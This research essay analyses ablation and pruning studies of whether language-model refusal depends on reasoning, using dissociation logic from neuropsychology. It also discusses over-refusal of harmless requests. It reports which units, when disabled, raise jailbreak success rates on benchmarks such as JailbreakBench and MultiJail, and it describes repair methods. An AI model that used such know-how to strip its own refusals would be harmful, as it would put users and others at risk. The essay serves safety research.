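Researchers can also increase the damage in small steps. In the shared-resource model, reasoning fails once less than 70% of the resource is left, and refusal fails below 20%. If reasoning had its own units, researchers could disable all of them without affecting refusal. In practice, a growing ablation eventually reaches units that everything depends on, so each step needs a random control of the same size. If reasoning fails much sooner under targeted damage than under random damage, but refusal fails at the same point under both,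 the chosen units probably matter for reasoning in particular.

*Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients* (Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues, 2026) shows that such a series is feasible. The researchers added random noise to the weights of a picture-naming model instead of setting activations to zero. They tested ten noise levels and ten proportions of units in each of 40 layers, and repeated every combination with 50 random seeds. The mildest damage reduced correct answers by about 5 to 10 percentage points, and the most severe left only 10 to 25% correct. They could therefore follow how performance declined, whereas a single before-and-after comparison gives only one point.

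Researchers can also look for an ablation that stops refusal but leaves reasoning intact. Finding one would rule out the shared-resource model. In that model, any damage severe enough to stop refusal leaves less than 20% of the resource, and reasoning has already failed by that point. Some researchers have tried to find such an ablation by disabling units that matter for safety.

### Double dissociation

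Teuber proposed the same remedy, called a double dissociation, for studies of brain injuries. If damage in one place impairs sight but spares touch, and damage elsewhere does the opposite, then one task being harder can't by itself explain the results.

Two patients with memory problems show why the method became influential. HM, whose surgeons had removed parts of both temporal lobes, could repeat back six digits but could not form new long-term memories. In the leading theory of the 1960s, information had to pass through short-term memory to reach long-term memory, so HM's condition could be explained as the loss of only the later stage. KF, who had a severe head injury, could recall only the first of two digits after hearing them, but could form new long-term memories normally. This combination would have been impossible if the theory had been right.

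Researchers can misread a double dissociation if they compare the two abilities only within each patient, or within each damaged model. Shallice showed how, and his argument is easy to apply to reasoning and refusal. Suppose they again share one resource. Refusal withstands mild damage and then collapses, while reasoning declines steadily:

| Damage | Reasoning | Refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 70% | 95% |
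| Severe | 20% | 5% |

Damage to a single resource that both tasks use can look like a double dissociation, with refusal surviving better under mild damage and reasoning surviving better under severe damage. In this case, the severely damaged model is worse at both tasks. To exclude the single-resource explanation, researchers have to compare the two ablations on each task and show that the safety ablation reduces refusal more than the reasoning ablation does, while the reasoning ablation reduces reasoning more.

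Shallice's argument assumes that losing some of a resource never improves performance. This would be false for a language model in which units that help reasoning also suppress refusal. In *On the Methods of Cognitive Neuropsychology*, Glymour (1994) leaves such suppression out of a formal analysis of brain-injury evidence, noting that with it, an injury could create an ability that healthy people lack.

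The undamaged model is an important third point of comparison because a single resource might help reasoning while suppressing refusal. If so, the undamaged model should refuse least. If it instead outperforms both damaged models on both tasks, no single resource can explain the results, whether it helps refusal or suppresses it. Psychologists call this pattern a reversed association, in which two measures rise together between some conditions and move in opposite directions between others. Kadlec and van Rooij argue that it is sufficient to infer at least two underlying processes. Dunn and Kirsner introduced the framework in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes* (1988) and showed that an ordinary double dissociation is not enough, because a single process can produce one.

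Even if there are two processes, they need not be separate systems, one for each ability. Glymour imagines a person who names shapes using two modules in a row, where ovals demand more of the first module and rectangles demand more of the second. Slight damage to the first module leaves the person able to name only rectangles, and slight damage to the second leaves only ovals. This is a perfect double dissociation, even though both tasks use both modules. In a language model, reasoning might likewise demand more of some heads and refusal more of others, even though both need all of them. Glymour concludes that inferences of this kind depend almost entirely on knowing how demanding each task is.

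David Plaut demonstrated the problem in a working network in 1995, in a simulation that Bullinaria describes in *Connectionist Neuropsychology* (2005). The network learned to get from the spelling of 40 words to their meaning and pronunciation, and had a group of "clean-up" units that helped it settle on the right meaning. Removing connections near the spelling input mostly harmed abstract words, while removing connections to the clean-up units mostly harmed concrete words, which had more features of meaning and relied more on those units. Both parts of the network helped to read both kinds of word, to different degrees. Bullinaria thinks the remaining disagreement is only about whether to call the two damaged parts "modules". That seems right, but the word matters if readers take a double dissociation to mean that one part reads abstract words and the other concrete ones.

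Chance can also produce what looks like a double dissociation. Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024), in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, trained ten simpler networks and made ten copies of each to serve as 100 simulated patients. They then randomly removed between 10 and 80% of the connections from spelling to meaning. Most of the damaged networks did worse on abstract words than on concrete ones, but at every level of damage some showed the reverse. The opposite deficits came from the same type of damage to the same set of connections. Juola and Plunkett (2000), in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, regard such cases as the two tails of a bell curve. An experimenter who picked one network from each tail could present them as a double dissociation. Language model researchers can avoid this by repeating an ablation many times on identical copies of a model,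 which neuropsychologists cannot do with patients.

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) tested the method on a device whose workings engineers already understand. The study simulated a processor from an early games console, removed each of its 3,510 transistors in turn, and checked whether it could still start Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Removing any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, removing any of 1,560 others stopped all three games, and removing any of the remaining 385 stopped one or two. The transistors that only Donkey Kong needed perform elementary operations, such as helping to add numbers, rather than anything specific to that game. Similarly, a head whose loss harms only commonsense answers might perform some basic operation needed to answer the test questions but not to refuse blunt harmful requests.

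Dissociations are still useful evidence. Davies argues that neuropsychologists were never entitled to treat a double dissociation as proof of separate modules, and that few did. They used it to compare explanations, and KF's memory made one theory much less plausible. Hu and colleagues' result can be used the same way. It counts against the view that a chat model must be able to answer commonsense questions to refuse blunt harmful requests. It does much less to show whether refusal has its own units or is an easy task for a shared system.

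### Four claims about refusal

Hu and colleagues present the ablation as part of a broader account in which models learn to refuse by spotting surface markers, do not reason when they refuse, do not understand why a request is harmful, and are easy to fool as a result. Some of these claims could be true and others false, and ablating a trained model directly tests only the claim that it does not reason when it refuses. Even then, the ablation can show only that refusing the kind of request the experimenters tried does not require the kind of reasoning they removed.

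A model may still refuse after its reasoning-critical neurons are switched off, even if reasoning helped it learn to refuse. A child may work out 7 × 8 by repeated addition for months and later just remember that it is 56. If the child then lost the ability to add, they would still remember the answer. Similarly, a model trained on written rationales could come to refuse automatically. To study this, researchers could repeat the ablation on copies of a model saved at different stages of training. If the early copies stopped refusing and the later ones did not, refusal had probably become less dependent on reasoning over time.

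Reblitz-Richardson's experiment on OLMo-3 suggested that a model can also understand harm without using all of that understanding to refuse. Stable refusal after an ablation is therefore weak evidence about what the model understands. Asking the model who could get hurt if it answered would be more informative.

Attack success rates can measure how easily a model is tricked into answering requests it should refuse, without any ablation. Whether the model reasons does not determine how easily it is tricked. A model that refused everything except a short list of approved questions would be hard to trick and need no reasoning, while a model that reasoned carefully might still explain how to open a neighbour's lock to someone with a convincing story about a lost key.

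An ablation could still test Hu and colleagues' explanation of why disguised requests succeed. If chat models don't use reasoning on these requests, disabling it should let through no more of them than a matched random ablation does.

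## Disabling reasoning units in reasoning models: refusal rises in one study and falls in another

Reasoning models often answer more harmful requests than comparable chat models. Li and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025) proposed that reasoning training hides a model's safety behaviour rather than destroying it. On this view, a harmful prompt activates the newly trained reasoning mechanism so strongly that the older safety mechanism has no effect.

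If the masking hypothesis is right, disabling the units used for reasoning should make the model refuse more often. Li and colleagues expected safety to stay about the same if the hypothesis was wrong, and did not discuss the possibility that the model would refuse less often.

### Safety prompts also lowered mathematics scores

In their pruning experiment, Li and colleagues used a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and a Qwen model with 7 billion. DeepSeek had distilled both from its much larger model R1, meaning it trained them to imitate R1's traces. Li and colleagues measured attack success rates on two sets of openly harmful requests, JailbreakBench and AdvBench, with a version of Llama Guard as the judge. They tested reasoning on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems.

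Before disabling anything, the researchers tried adding safety text to the prompt. The ICD method adds examples of refusals, PAT adds a string optimised to prevent harmful answers, and Self-Reminder adds an instruction to behave responsibly.

| Model | Added text | JailbreakBench | AdvBench | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled Llama-8B | None | 33% | 29% | 88% |
| | ICD | 17% | 1% | 77% |
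| | PAT | 19% | 21% | 81% |
| | Self-Reminder | 27% | 13% | 75% |
| R1-distilled Qwen-7B | None | 45% | 29% | 92% |
| | ICD | 23% | 1% | 81% |
| | PAT | 29% | 11% | 87% |
| | Self-Reminder | 34% | 17% | 83% |

Every method made the models safer and worse at mathematics. Li and colleagues inferred that the safety mechanism had survived the reasoning training, and that safety and reasoning might be mutually exclusive in these models.

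The figures only loosely fit the idea of mutual exclusion. If each mechanism suppressed the other, larger gains in safety should come with larger losses in mathematics. But in the Llama-based model, PAT lowered the JailbreakBench rate by 14 points and the GSM8K score by 7, while Self-Reminder lowered the JailbreakBench rate by only 6 points and the GSM8K score by 13. The extra text may simply have distracted the models from the problems.

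A model also probably doesn't need an older safety mechanism to respond to such prompts. ICD gives the model examples of refusals, which it can imitate. Qi and colleagues made even a base model mostly harmless by forcing its responses to begin with an apology.

### Choosing which weights to remove

The ablation was meant to be a more direct test. Li and colleagues call the units they removed "neurons", but they scored single weights, the individual numbers in a model's weight matrices. Their measure was the Wanda score, which Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, devised for making models smaller:

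score = |W| × ‖X‖.

Here |W| is the absolute value of the weight, and ‖X‖ is the norm of the input it multiplies, calculated as the square root of the sum of the input's squared values over all the tokens in a text sample. A small weight can therefore score higher than a large one. For example, a weight of 0.2 with an input norm of 40 scores 8, while a weight of 0.7 with an input norm of 10 scores 7.

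Sun and colleagues compared the weights within each row of a matrix and removed those with the lowest scores. After they removed half the weights of Llama-2-70B, its average accuracy on seven tasks barely changed, from 67.08% to 67.03%. Llama-2-7B's accuracy fell more, from 59.71% to 56.24%.

A low score is thus good evidence that a model can do without a weight, but a high score is much weaker evidence that the weight serves a particular ability, because a large weight with a large input will score highly on almost any text. For example, when Wei and colleagues removed the weights of Llama-2-7B-Chat that scored highest on safety data, the model lost its safety behaviour, but its average accuracy on general tasks also fell from 0.58 to about 0.35.

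They dealt with this by taking a set difference, listing the top-scoring weights on safety data and excluding any that were also top-scoring on general instructions. Li and colleagues reversed the method by listing the top 40% of weights on S1K, a set of difficult problems with reasoning traces, and excluding any that were in the top 30% on a safety dataset built from AdvBench.

With ten invented weights from a single row, the rule works like this:

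| Weight | Size | Input norm, reasoning data | Reasoning score | Input norm, safety data | Safety score | Removed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 10 | 9.0 | 10 | 9.0 | No |
| B | 0.2 | 40 | 8.0 | 5 | 1.0 | Yes |
| C | 0.7 | 10 | 7.0 | 9 | 6.3 | No |
| D | 0.5 | 12 | 6.0 | 4 | 2.0 | Yes |
| E | 0.5 | 8 | 4.0 | 14 | 7.0 | No |
| F | 0.3 | 10 | 3.0 | 10 | 3.0 | No |
| G | 0.4 | 5 | 2.0 | 10 | 4.0 | No |
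| H | 0.1 | 15 | 1.5 | 15 | 1.5 | No |
| I | 0.25 | 4 | 1.0 | 10 | 2.5 | No |
| J | 0.1 | 5 | 0.5 | 5 | 0.5 | No |

The top four weights for reasoning are A, B, C and D, and the top three for safety are A, E and C. A and C are on both lists, so the experimenter leaves them alone and sets only B and D to zero.

A and C are among the most important weights for reasoning, but the rule spares them because they also matter for safety. Suppose the model does reason its way to a refusal, and uses A and C both to solve equations and to work out who might get hurt by a home-made bomb. Because the rule spares weights that reasoning and refusal share, the model could keep refusing after this ablation even if its refusals depended heavily on reasoning. The experiment can still test the masking hypothesis, which only requires that some weights used for reasoning but not for safety suppress refusals.

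### The pruned models gave fewer harmful answers

After Li and colleagues removed the selected weights, both models gave fewer harmful answers on both benchmarks. They plot the new rates but don't state them in the text, where they call the change a "clear improvement" in one place and a "full restoration" of safe behaviour in another. In a talk on the same work, *Finding & Reactivating Safety Mechanisms of Post-Trained LLMs*, co-author Wang (2025) said that the rate of harmful answers dropped dramatically. Removing a random 20% of the weights did not affect safety.

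The starting rates of 29 to 45% left plenty of room for change in either direction, unlike those of the chat models in Hu and colleagues' experiment. The random control is another improvement, but it may have removed a different number of weights from the targeted ablation. Li and colleagues do not state what share of the weights the targeted ablation removed, but their thresholds put it between 10% and 40%. It removed 40 − 30 = 10% if all the protected weights were also top scorers for reasoning, and the full 40% if none were. If the two rankings were unrelated, it removed 0.4 × 0.7 = 28%. The true share is probably towards the lower end, since the size of a weight counts equally in both scores.

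The kind of weight removed matters as well as the number. Every weight in the targeted set was in the top 40% on the reasoning data, while about three-fifths of randomly drawn weights fall below that cutoff, where removing them does less damage. A stricter control would score the weights on unrelated material, such as recipes or film reviews, exclude the same safety set and remove an equal number. If the models then became just as safe, the safety gain would have had little to do with reasoning.

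The random result is also surprising. When Wei and colleagues randomly removed 10% of a chat model's weights, both its accuracy and its safety declined. Li and colleagues removed twice as much from models of similar size and saw no change in safety. Perhaps the distilled models were less safe to begin with, but one would still expect such damage to affect their answers somehow.

### The same benchmarks shaped the ablation and tested it

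Li and colleagues used AdvBench both to decide which weights to protect and to measure safety afterwards, and they do not mention using separate requests for each. If they used the same requests, the pruned models may have done well on AdvBench partly because they had kept the weights that matter most for those requests. To avoid this problem, Wei and colleagues had split AdvBench, using 420 requests to score weights and another 100 to test the model.

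Li and colleagues chose the two thresholds by how safe the pruned model was on JailbreakBench. Trying several settings and keeping the safest will make an ablation look more effective than it is, and they did no comparable search for the random control. They also give no error bars. JailbreakBench contains 100 harmful requests, so a rate of 33% has a standard error of nearly 5 points. These problems could not easily produce a fall from 45% to almost nothing, but they could enlarge a modest effect. Testing on a third benchmark that played no part in the selection would show, with little extra work, whether they did.

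The larger gap concerns what else the pruned models could do. Li and colleagues report no GSM8K scores for them, so it is unclear how much their reasoning suffered. They do not report how often these models refused harmless requests either. A low attack success rate could therefore mean any of three things:

- The model refuses harmful requests and still answers harmless ones, as the masking hypothesis implies.
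- It refuses nearly everything.
- It can no longer write a coherent answer, and the judge counts the garbled text as safe.

The selection rule makes the second possibility quite plausible. It keeps the weights that matter for producing refusals and removes some that matter for extended reasoning. A model damaged in this way might refuse harmless requests, such as help with long division, as well as harmful ones.

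### What the training might have masked

The masking explanation also requires that the model had a safety mechanism before its reasoning training. Li and colleagues compare the distilled models with chat versions of Llama and Qwen, which are much safer, but they also note that DeepSeek did not build the distilled models on safety-trained ones. That would mean the distilled models were not built from the safer chat models and may never have had the mechanism that the training supposedly masked. They could still have picked up some tendency to refuse from their original training text or from R1's traces.

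OpenThinker-7B would have been a better subject. Its developers started from a safety-trained chat model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the resulting model gives harmful answers to 43% of the JailbreakBench requests. Li and colleagues include it in later experiments, but they compare targeted and random pruning only on the two distilled models.

Even if something is suppressing refusals, it may not be reasoning. Every problem in S1K has a full worked answer, so training on such data may teach a model to answer whatever it is asked. The weights that score highly on S1K could support this habit as well as reasoning. Removing them might restore refusals by weakening the habit, whether or not it affected reasoning. Results from other specialised models are consistent with this explanation. On JailbreakBench, Li and colleagues found attack success rates of 66% for a medical model and 47% for a financial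 one, and they conclude that training in any specialism can mask safety.

### A repair based on the pruned model

Li and colleagues used the pruned models to develop a repair method called SafeReAct. A pruned model is of little practical use if it has lost its reasoning, but it can serve as a guide to safe internal states. The method gives the original model a small set of extra trainable weights, using a common technique called LoRA, and trains them on two objectives:

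- On harmful prompts, the model's internal state in every fifth layer should match that of the pruned model.
- On reasoning problems, its internal state should stay close to what it was before.

When the pruned model reads a harmful prompt, it also receives the sentence "Remember you should not generate any harmful or misleading content." The training objective is

L = α(1 − t/2T) × L(align) + α(t/2T) × L(retain),

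where t is the current step, T is the total number of steps and α sets the overall strength. At the start all the weight is on the first objective, and by the end the two count equally.

After 300 steps, the two distilled models, OpenThinker, and a 14-billion-parameter distilled model all gave harmful answers to at most 1% of requests on either benchmark. Their accuracy on GSM8K and on a harder mathematics test fell by at most 2 points. Refusals of harmless requests rose from 2–3% to 3–4% in the models Li and colleagues checked. They counted these refusals by looking for stock phrases.

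The repaired models reason almost as well as before and refuse nearly every harmful request, so one model can do both. Under the masking hypothesis, any conflict between reasoning and refusal must therefore lie in which of them a harmful prompt activates.

The success of the repair is weaker evidence about why pruning worked. The guide model was both pruned and given a one-sentence safety reminder, and the reminder may account for much of the effect. Running SafeReAct with an unpruned guide that receives the same reminder would show how much the pruning adds.

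### Evidence for suppression from another ablation

An independent study of the same two distilled models supports part of the hypothesis. In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a probe to predict from a model's internal state whether it would refuse, then tracked the probe's score through the reasoning trace. On harmful prompts, the score rose and stayed high for most of the trace, then dropped sharply at the last few tokens, where the model closes the trace and begins its answer.

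To find the cause, they fed each attention head's output at that point to the probe separately. A small number of heads, mostly in the deeper layers, lowered the score. Switching off 3% of the heads cut the attack success rate on JailbreakBench from about 32% to below 10% in both models.

This is good evidence that something in these models suppresses refusals they would otherwise make. It does not show that reasoning is the suppressor, because Yin and colleagues chose the heads for their effect on refusal, not for their role in solving problems. The timing is also evidence against a simple version of masking, in which active reasoning overrides the safety mechanism. The refusal score should then be low while the model reasons, but it was high until the trace ended. The trace still has some effect, since cutting it short made the drop in the score smaller and refusals more common.

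However, Yin and colleagues trained the probe on AdvBench requests and ordinary conversations, so a high score partway through a trace might reflect a harmful topic rather than an intention to refuse.

Safety improvements from small amounts of training also suggest that the distilled models are close to being safe. Yin and colleagues used the size of the drop to pick 700 training examples, and training on them lowered the JailbreakBench rates to 5% and 3%. *R1-Act* (2025) reports large safety gains in several reasoning models from 1,000 examples and 90 minutes of training on one graphics card. Such quick learning is easier to explain if the models could already identify what is harmful, but they could have that ability without an intact mechanism for refusing.

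### Good reasoning followed by a harmful answer

Zhang and colleagues wanted to know why reasoning models are easier to attack in languages such as Nepali and Bengali, even though the models often write their reasoning traces in English whatever the language of the prompt. Either the models reason less carefully about harm when the prompt is not in English, or they reason well and then fail to act on that reasoning. The team studied Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Google's Gemma4-12B, whose thinking users can turn on or off.

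Zhang and colleagues tested the first explanation by swapping traces. For each harmful prompt in MultiJail, a benchmark of 315 requests in several languages, they took the trace the model had written for the English version and used it to replace the trace for the Chinese, Korean, Thai, Afrikaans, Nepali or Bengali version. They then let the model write its answer.

| | Qwen3-8B | Gemma4-12B |
|---|---|---|
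| English prompt, own trace | 11.75% | 4.76% |
| Six other languages, own trace | 16.09% | 8.41% |
| Six other languages, English prompt's trace | 16.03% | 7.99% |

Replacing the reasoning traces with those from the English prompts barely changed the attack success rate. It closed about 1% of the gap between English and the other languages for Qwen and about 12% for Gemma. In the clearest example, Qwen with the English traces still gave harmful answers to 27.94% of the Nepali prompts, more than double its rate on the English prompts. The content of the trace therefore does not alone determine the answer.

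Zhang and colleagues concluded that the models fail to carry their safety reasoning into answers in other languages. Their data support this more strongly for Gemma than for Qwen. A trace classified as safe preceded roughly half to two-thirds of Gemma's harmful answers in each of the six languages, but only about a fifth to a third of Qwen's. Most of Qwen's harmful answers therefore followed a trace that was not classified as safe.

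The swap does not show that traces are unimportant, because both traces may contain the same judgement that the request is harmful. To test whether that judgement affects the answer, the experimenter has to change it or interfere with the parts of the model that pass it on.

### Finding units that matter when thinking is on

Zhang and colleagues tried the second approach. They selected their units, which are single rows or columns of attention matrices, in three steps:

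1. Run the model twice on translated versions of 700 harmful prompts, once with thinking on and once with it off.
2. Switch off one unit at a time while the model processes its final answer, and measure how far the model's internal state moves as a result.
3. In each layer, list the 3% of units with the largest effect when thinking is on, and cross out any that are also in the top 3% when it is off.

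The last step is another set difference, but it uses scores from ablations instead of the sizes of weights and inputs. The remaining units should be those that affect the answer mainly when the model has a reasoning trace to draw on. Zhang and colleagues call them "safety think neurons".

The rule compares ranks, so it can select a unit that is nearly as important with thinking off as with it on. For example, a unit in the top 2% with thinking on and the top 4% with it off would qualify. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the selected units need not be inactive when thinking is off.

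### Disabling them made the models less safe

The experimenters then disabled all the selected units at once and compared the result with a matched random control. The next table shows the average attack success rate across languages on MultiJail and AdvBench-X, a translated version of AdvBench.

| Model and benchmark | Undamaged | Random units disabled | Selected units disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
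| Qwen3-8B, MultiJail | 15.46% | 15.87% | 31.07% |
| Gemma4-12B, MultiJail | 7.89% | 9.43% | 51.79% |
| Qwen3-8B, AdvBench-X | 10.27% | 10.66% | 16.32% |
| Gemma4-12B, AdvBench-X | 2.30% | 3.43% | 40.52% |

On MultiJail, the rate of successful attacks doubled for Qwen and rose more than sixfold for Gemma, while random damage of the same size made little difference. This result is harder to dismiss than the fall in harmful answers that Li and colleagues found, because a badly damaged model can look safer just by producing nonsense. Nonsense could not have raised the rate here, since the judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o, counted an attack as successful only if the answer served the purpose of the harmful request. The damaged models must still have been writing usable text.

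Zhang and colleagues also tested Gemma on MGSM, a multilingual set of school mathematics problems. Accuracy stayed near its normal level of about 92% at the chosen 3% threshold but fell to 83.6% at 5%. At 3%, then, disabling the units harmed safety far more than problem-solving, and Gemma does not need those units to reason about arithmetic.

### Whether the units carry the trace

The ablation is strong evidence that the selected units support refusal, but there is less evidence that they do so by carrying safety reasoning from the trace into the answer.

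To support this explanation, Zhang and colleagues measured how much of the attention output during the answer comes from the reasoning trace. They took this share for an English prompt and subtracted the share for the same prompt in another language. Before any intervention, the average difference was about 4 for both models. Disabling the selected units widened it by about 0.7, while disabling random ones hardly changed it. They interpret this as weaker use of the trace in the other languages. The change is consistent with that interpretation, but it is modest compared with the jump in Gemma's harmful answers. The difference can also grow because the English answers draw more on their traces.

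Gemma's mathematics scores are also puzzling. A reasoning model usually solves a problem in its trace and then repeats the solution in its answer, so if the selected units carried the content of traces in general, disabling them should have hurt mathematics as well. Perhaps copying a number is so easy that other units can do it, or perhaps the selected units carry only certain kinds of content. They might also help to produce refusals directly. Zhang and colleagues selected them for their effect on answers to harmful prompts, and a unit that helps to phrase a refusal after a trace could have that effect without carrying any content from the trace.

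Disabling the same units with thinking off would help to separate these explanations. If harmful answers became just as common, the units could not have been affecting them through the trace. A second test is to turn thinking off without disabling any units. A model that has lost access to its trace should behave roughly like one that never wrote a trace. If Gemma gave harmful answers to far fewer than 52% of the prompts in this test, disabling the units must have damaged something other than access to the trace.

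The training method that gives *ACTR* its name offers a little more evidence. Zhang and colleagues rewarded the models whenever the trace and the answer were both safe or both unsafe, and updated only the selected units. Qwen's MultiJail rate fell from 15.46% to 1.63%. Updating random units lowered it almost as much, to 1.90%, so training can improve safety without changing the selected units specifically. But updating random units also raised Qwen's refusals of harmless requests from 4.4% to 52%, while updating the selected units raised them only to 6.4%. Training the selected units evidently targets harmful requests more precisely, which would make sense if those units carry information about harm.

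### Why the two ablations had opposite effects

Both studies describe their units in terms of reasoning, but their selection rules are nearly opposite. Li and colleagues selected weights that matter when a model solves problems and excluded those that matter when it refuses. Zhang and colleagues selected units that matter when a model answers harmful prompts after thinking. Many of these units are of the kind that Li and colleagues' rule was designed to exclude, so it is not very surprising that Li and colleagues' ablation spared refusal while Zhang and colleagues' damaged it.

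The studies also used different models. The distilled models are weakly protected, and something in them suppresses refusal at the end of the trace. Yin and colleagues found little or no such drop in refusal in the thinking version of Qwen3, the family that includes one of Zhang and colleagues' two models. A trace may therefore push the answer towards compliance in one model and towards refusal in another. If so, the answer depends on the trace in both, but weakening the trace's influence would make the first model safer and the second more dangerous, which would explain the opposite results.

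Applying each study's method to the other study's models would test this account. If it is right, disabling Zhang and colleagues' type of unit in the distilled models should reduce harmful answers. If the outcome depends mainly on how the units were chosen, harmful answers should increase, as they did in Qwen and Gemma. Li and colleagues' pruning could also be applied to Qwen3 and Gemma, with reasoning scores measured before and after.

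So far, the two studies support different and fairly narrow claims about whether refusal depends on reasoning. The pruning result suggests that the distilled models can avoid giving harmful answers without some of the weights they use to solve problems. It doesn't show whether the models reason about harm, because the pruning rule protected any weights that reasoning and refusal share. Masking think neurons shows that refusals in Qwen and Gemma depend on a small set of units that matter most after a reasoning trace. If those units carry the trace's conclusion, these models rely on their written reasoning to refuse, at least for some prompts.

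Neither account explains why the effect was so much larger in Gemma. Gemma was the safer model to begin with, and its attack success rate on MultiJail rose by 44 points, compared with 16 for Qwen. Gemma may rely more on its reasoning traces, or its refusals may depend on fewer units, so that the same 3% threshold removes a larger share of them.

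## Disabling safety units and measuring reasoning

Hu and colleagues found at most a single dissociation in chat models. To test for a double dissociation, researchers also have to disable units that a model needs for refusal and measure its reasoning. Reasoning should survive if refusal has its own units. If both abilities decline, they may share units, or disabling the units may have damaged the model's abilities in general.

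### Disabling safety neurons also hurt mathematics

Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) ran this experiment in *When Thinking Backfires* while studying why models answer harmful requests more often when they write a reasoning trace or have been trained on mathematics. They suspected that safety and reasoning compete for the same neurons.

To find safety neurons, Yan and colleagues took 300 harmful requests from the HEx-PHI benchmark and added an openly malicious sentence to each, such as a statement that the user plans to commit a crime with the information. The addition made refusal more likely, and Qwen3-4B's rate of harmful answers fell from 22.94% to 5%. For each pair of original and altered requests, they selected the neurons whose activation rose most with the added sentence, then kept only those selected in every pair. They set these neurons to zero and, as a control, did the same to an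 equal number of random neurons.

| Average change | Safety neurons disabled | Random neurons disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment rate | +13.26 | −2.19 |
| Mathematics accuracy | −18.19 | −7.32 |

The misalignment rate is the share of answers that GPT-4.1 scored at least 3 out of 5 for harmfulness. The changes are most likely in percentage points, although the paper writes them as percentages. The averages probably cover the four models in the rest of the neuron analysis (Qwen3-4B, Phi-3.5-Mini, Mistral-7B and OLMo2-1B).

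It is also slightly unclear what the units are. Yan and colleagues call them neurons, but their formulas refer to the "MLP residual stream", which could mean the numbers that a feed-forward block outputs. Each of those numbers is a sum of contributions from thousands of neurons, so setting one to zero would do much broader damage than disabling a single neuron.

### Shared neurons or generally important ones

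Disabling the safety neurons lowered mathematics accuracy by 10.87 points more than random damage did. Yan and colleagues concluded that mathematical reasoning is strongly entangled with the model's representations of safety. On this reading, some neurons help the model both refuse requests and do mathematics.

The selected neurons may instead matter for almost everything the model does. A neuron whose activation varies widely on all kinds of text is more likely to be selected, and disabling it would probably do more harm than disabling a typical neuron. Disabling random neurons is therefore a weak control. Wei and colleagues excluded weights that also matter for ordinary instructions, but Yan and colleagues did not do the same for neurons.

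The pairs of requests also test refusal only loosely, because Qwen3-4B already gave safe answers to about 77% of the original requests. In most pairs its behaviour was therefore safe both times, and the difference in activation might reflect only the added sentence. The added sentences all state a plan in the first person, and some of the selected neurons may respond to that.

Mathematics is also easy to damage. *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (2025) cites an earlier experiment in which models lost mathematical reasoning before language ability as researchers disabled more of the network. The random control fits this pattern, since it lowered mathematics accuracy by 7.32 points without making the models less safe.

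General damage is unlikely to be the whole explanation, however, since incoherent answers would have lowered the misalignment rate. At least some of the selected neurons therefore seem to support refusal in particular. (Yan and colleagues used HEx-PHI both to select the neurons and to measure safety, which may exaggerate the size of that effect but not the loss in mathematics.)

Testing a third ability, such as spelling or naming capital cities, would help distinguish between the two readings. If performance on it dropped as much as performance on mathematics, the disabled neurons would probably be important in general. If it stayed largely intact, the case for a special link between safety and mathematics would be stronger.

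### The Reciprocal Activation Shift

Yan and colleagues also looked for shared neurons during training. They fine-tuned models on mathematics and measured whether neurons became less active on harmful requests and more active on mathematics problems. Their measure, the Reciprocal Activation Shift (RAS), combines the two changes.

If a neuron's activation on harmful requests falls from 3 to 2, the loss counts as

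3 × (3 − 2) / 2 = 1.5.

A rise from 2 to 3 on mathematics problems also counts as 1.5. Averaging over a group of neurons gives S, the lost safety activation, and M, the gained mathematics activation. The RAS is their harmonic mean:

RAS = 2 × S × M / (S + M).

The RAS is the harmonic mean of S and M, so it is high only if both are high. If S and M are both 0.4, the RAS is 0.4. If S is 0.7 and M is 0.1, their ordinary average is still 0.4, but the RAS is only 0.175.

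The formula averages each change over the whole group before combining them, so the RAS cannot establish that the entanglement is within individual neurons, as Yan and colleagues describe it. Suppose a group has two neurons. If one has both the safety loss and the mathematics gain from the example above and the other does not change, S, M and the RAS are all 0.75. The RAS is also 0.75 if one neuron has the loss and the other has the gain, although neither has switched from one task to the other.

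The formula is also very sensitive to neurons that nearly stop responding. If a neuron's response falls from 3 to 0.1, the change counts as 3 × 2.9 / 0.1 = 87, which could outweigh all the other neurons in a small group.

Yan and colleagues tested whether the RAS predicts a loss of safety by correlating it with the change in misalignment rate across eight checkpoints saved while training on GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems.

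| Measure | OLMo2-1B | Qwen3-4B | Phi-3.5-Mini | Mistral-7B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAS, safety neurons | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| RAS, random neurons | 0.68 | −0.67 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Mathematics gain only | 0.78 | 0.76 | −0.18 | 0.79 | 0.54 |

The result for Qwen3-4B is strong, with a p-value of 0.003. But with only eight data points, a correlation has to reach about 0.71 to be significant at the 5% level. OLMo2 and Mistral are close to that threshold, and Phi falls well short. Checkpoints from one training run are also not independent, so any two quantities that drift steadily during training will correlate. The random neurons produced correlations of 0.68 in one model and −0.67 in another.

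The gain in mathematics alone predicted the loss of safety better than the RAS did in two of the four models. When Yan and colleagues trained on logic puzzles instead, the averages were almost equal, at 0.58 for the RAS and 0.56 for the gain on the reasoning task alone. The RAS may be a useful warning sign that training is reducing safety, but it is weak evidence that safety and reasoning use the same neurons.

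### Training that changes different neurons

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, later published as *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment*. They gave safety training to Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B and looked for the neurons whose activations changed most. Copying the activations of about 20,000 of these neurons, 3 to 6% of the total, from each safety-trained model into the same model before safety training restored over 90% of the safety gain. Copying the activations of random neurons from the same layers had no effect.

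To compare safety with other abilities, the researchers repeated the training on seven sets of human preferences: two each for safety, helpfulness and reasoning, and one for extracting information from text. They ranked the neurons by how much each kind of training changed them. The rankings for safety and helpfulness correlated strongly with each other, but the rankings for reasoning correlated much less with either.

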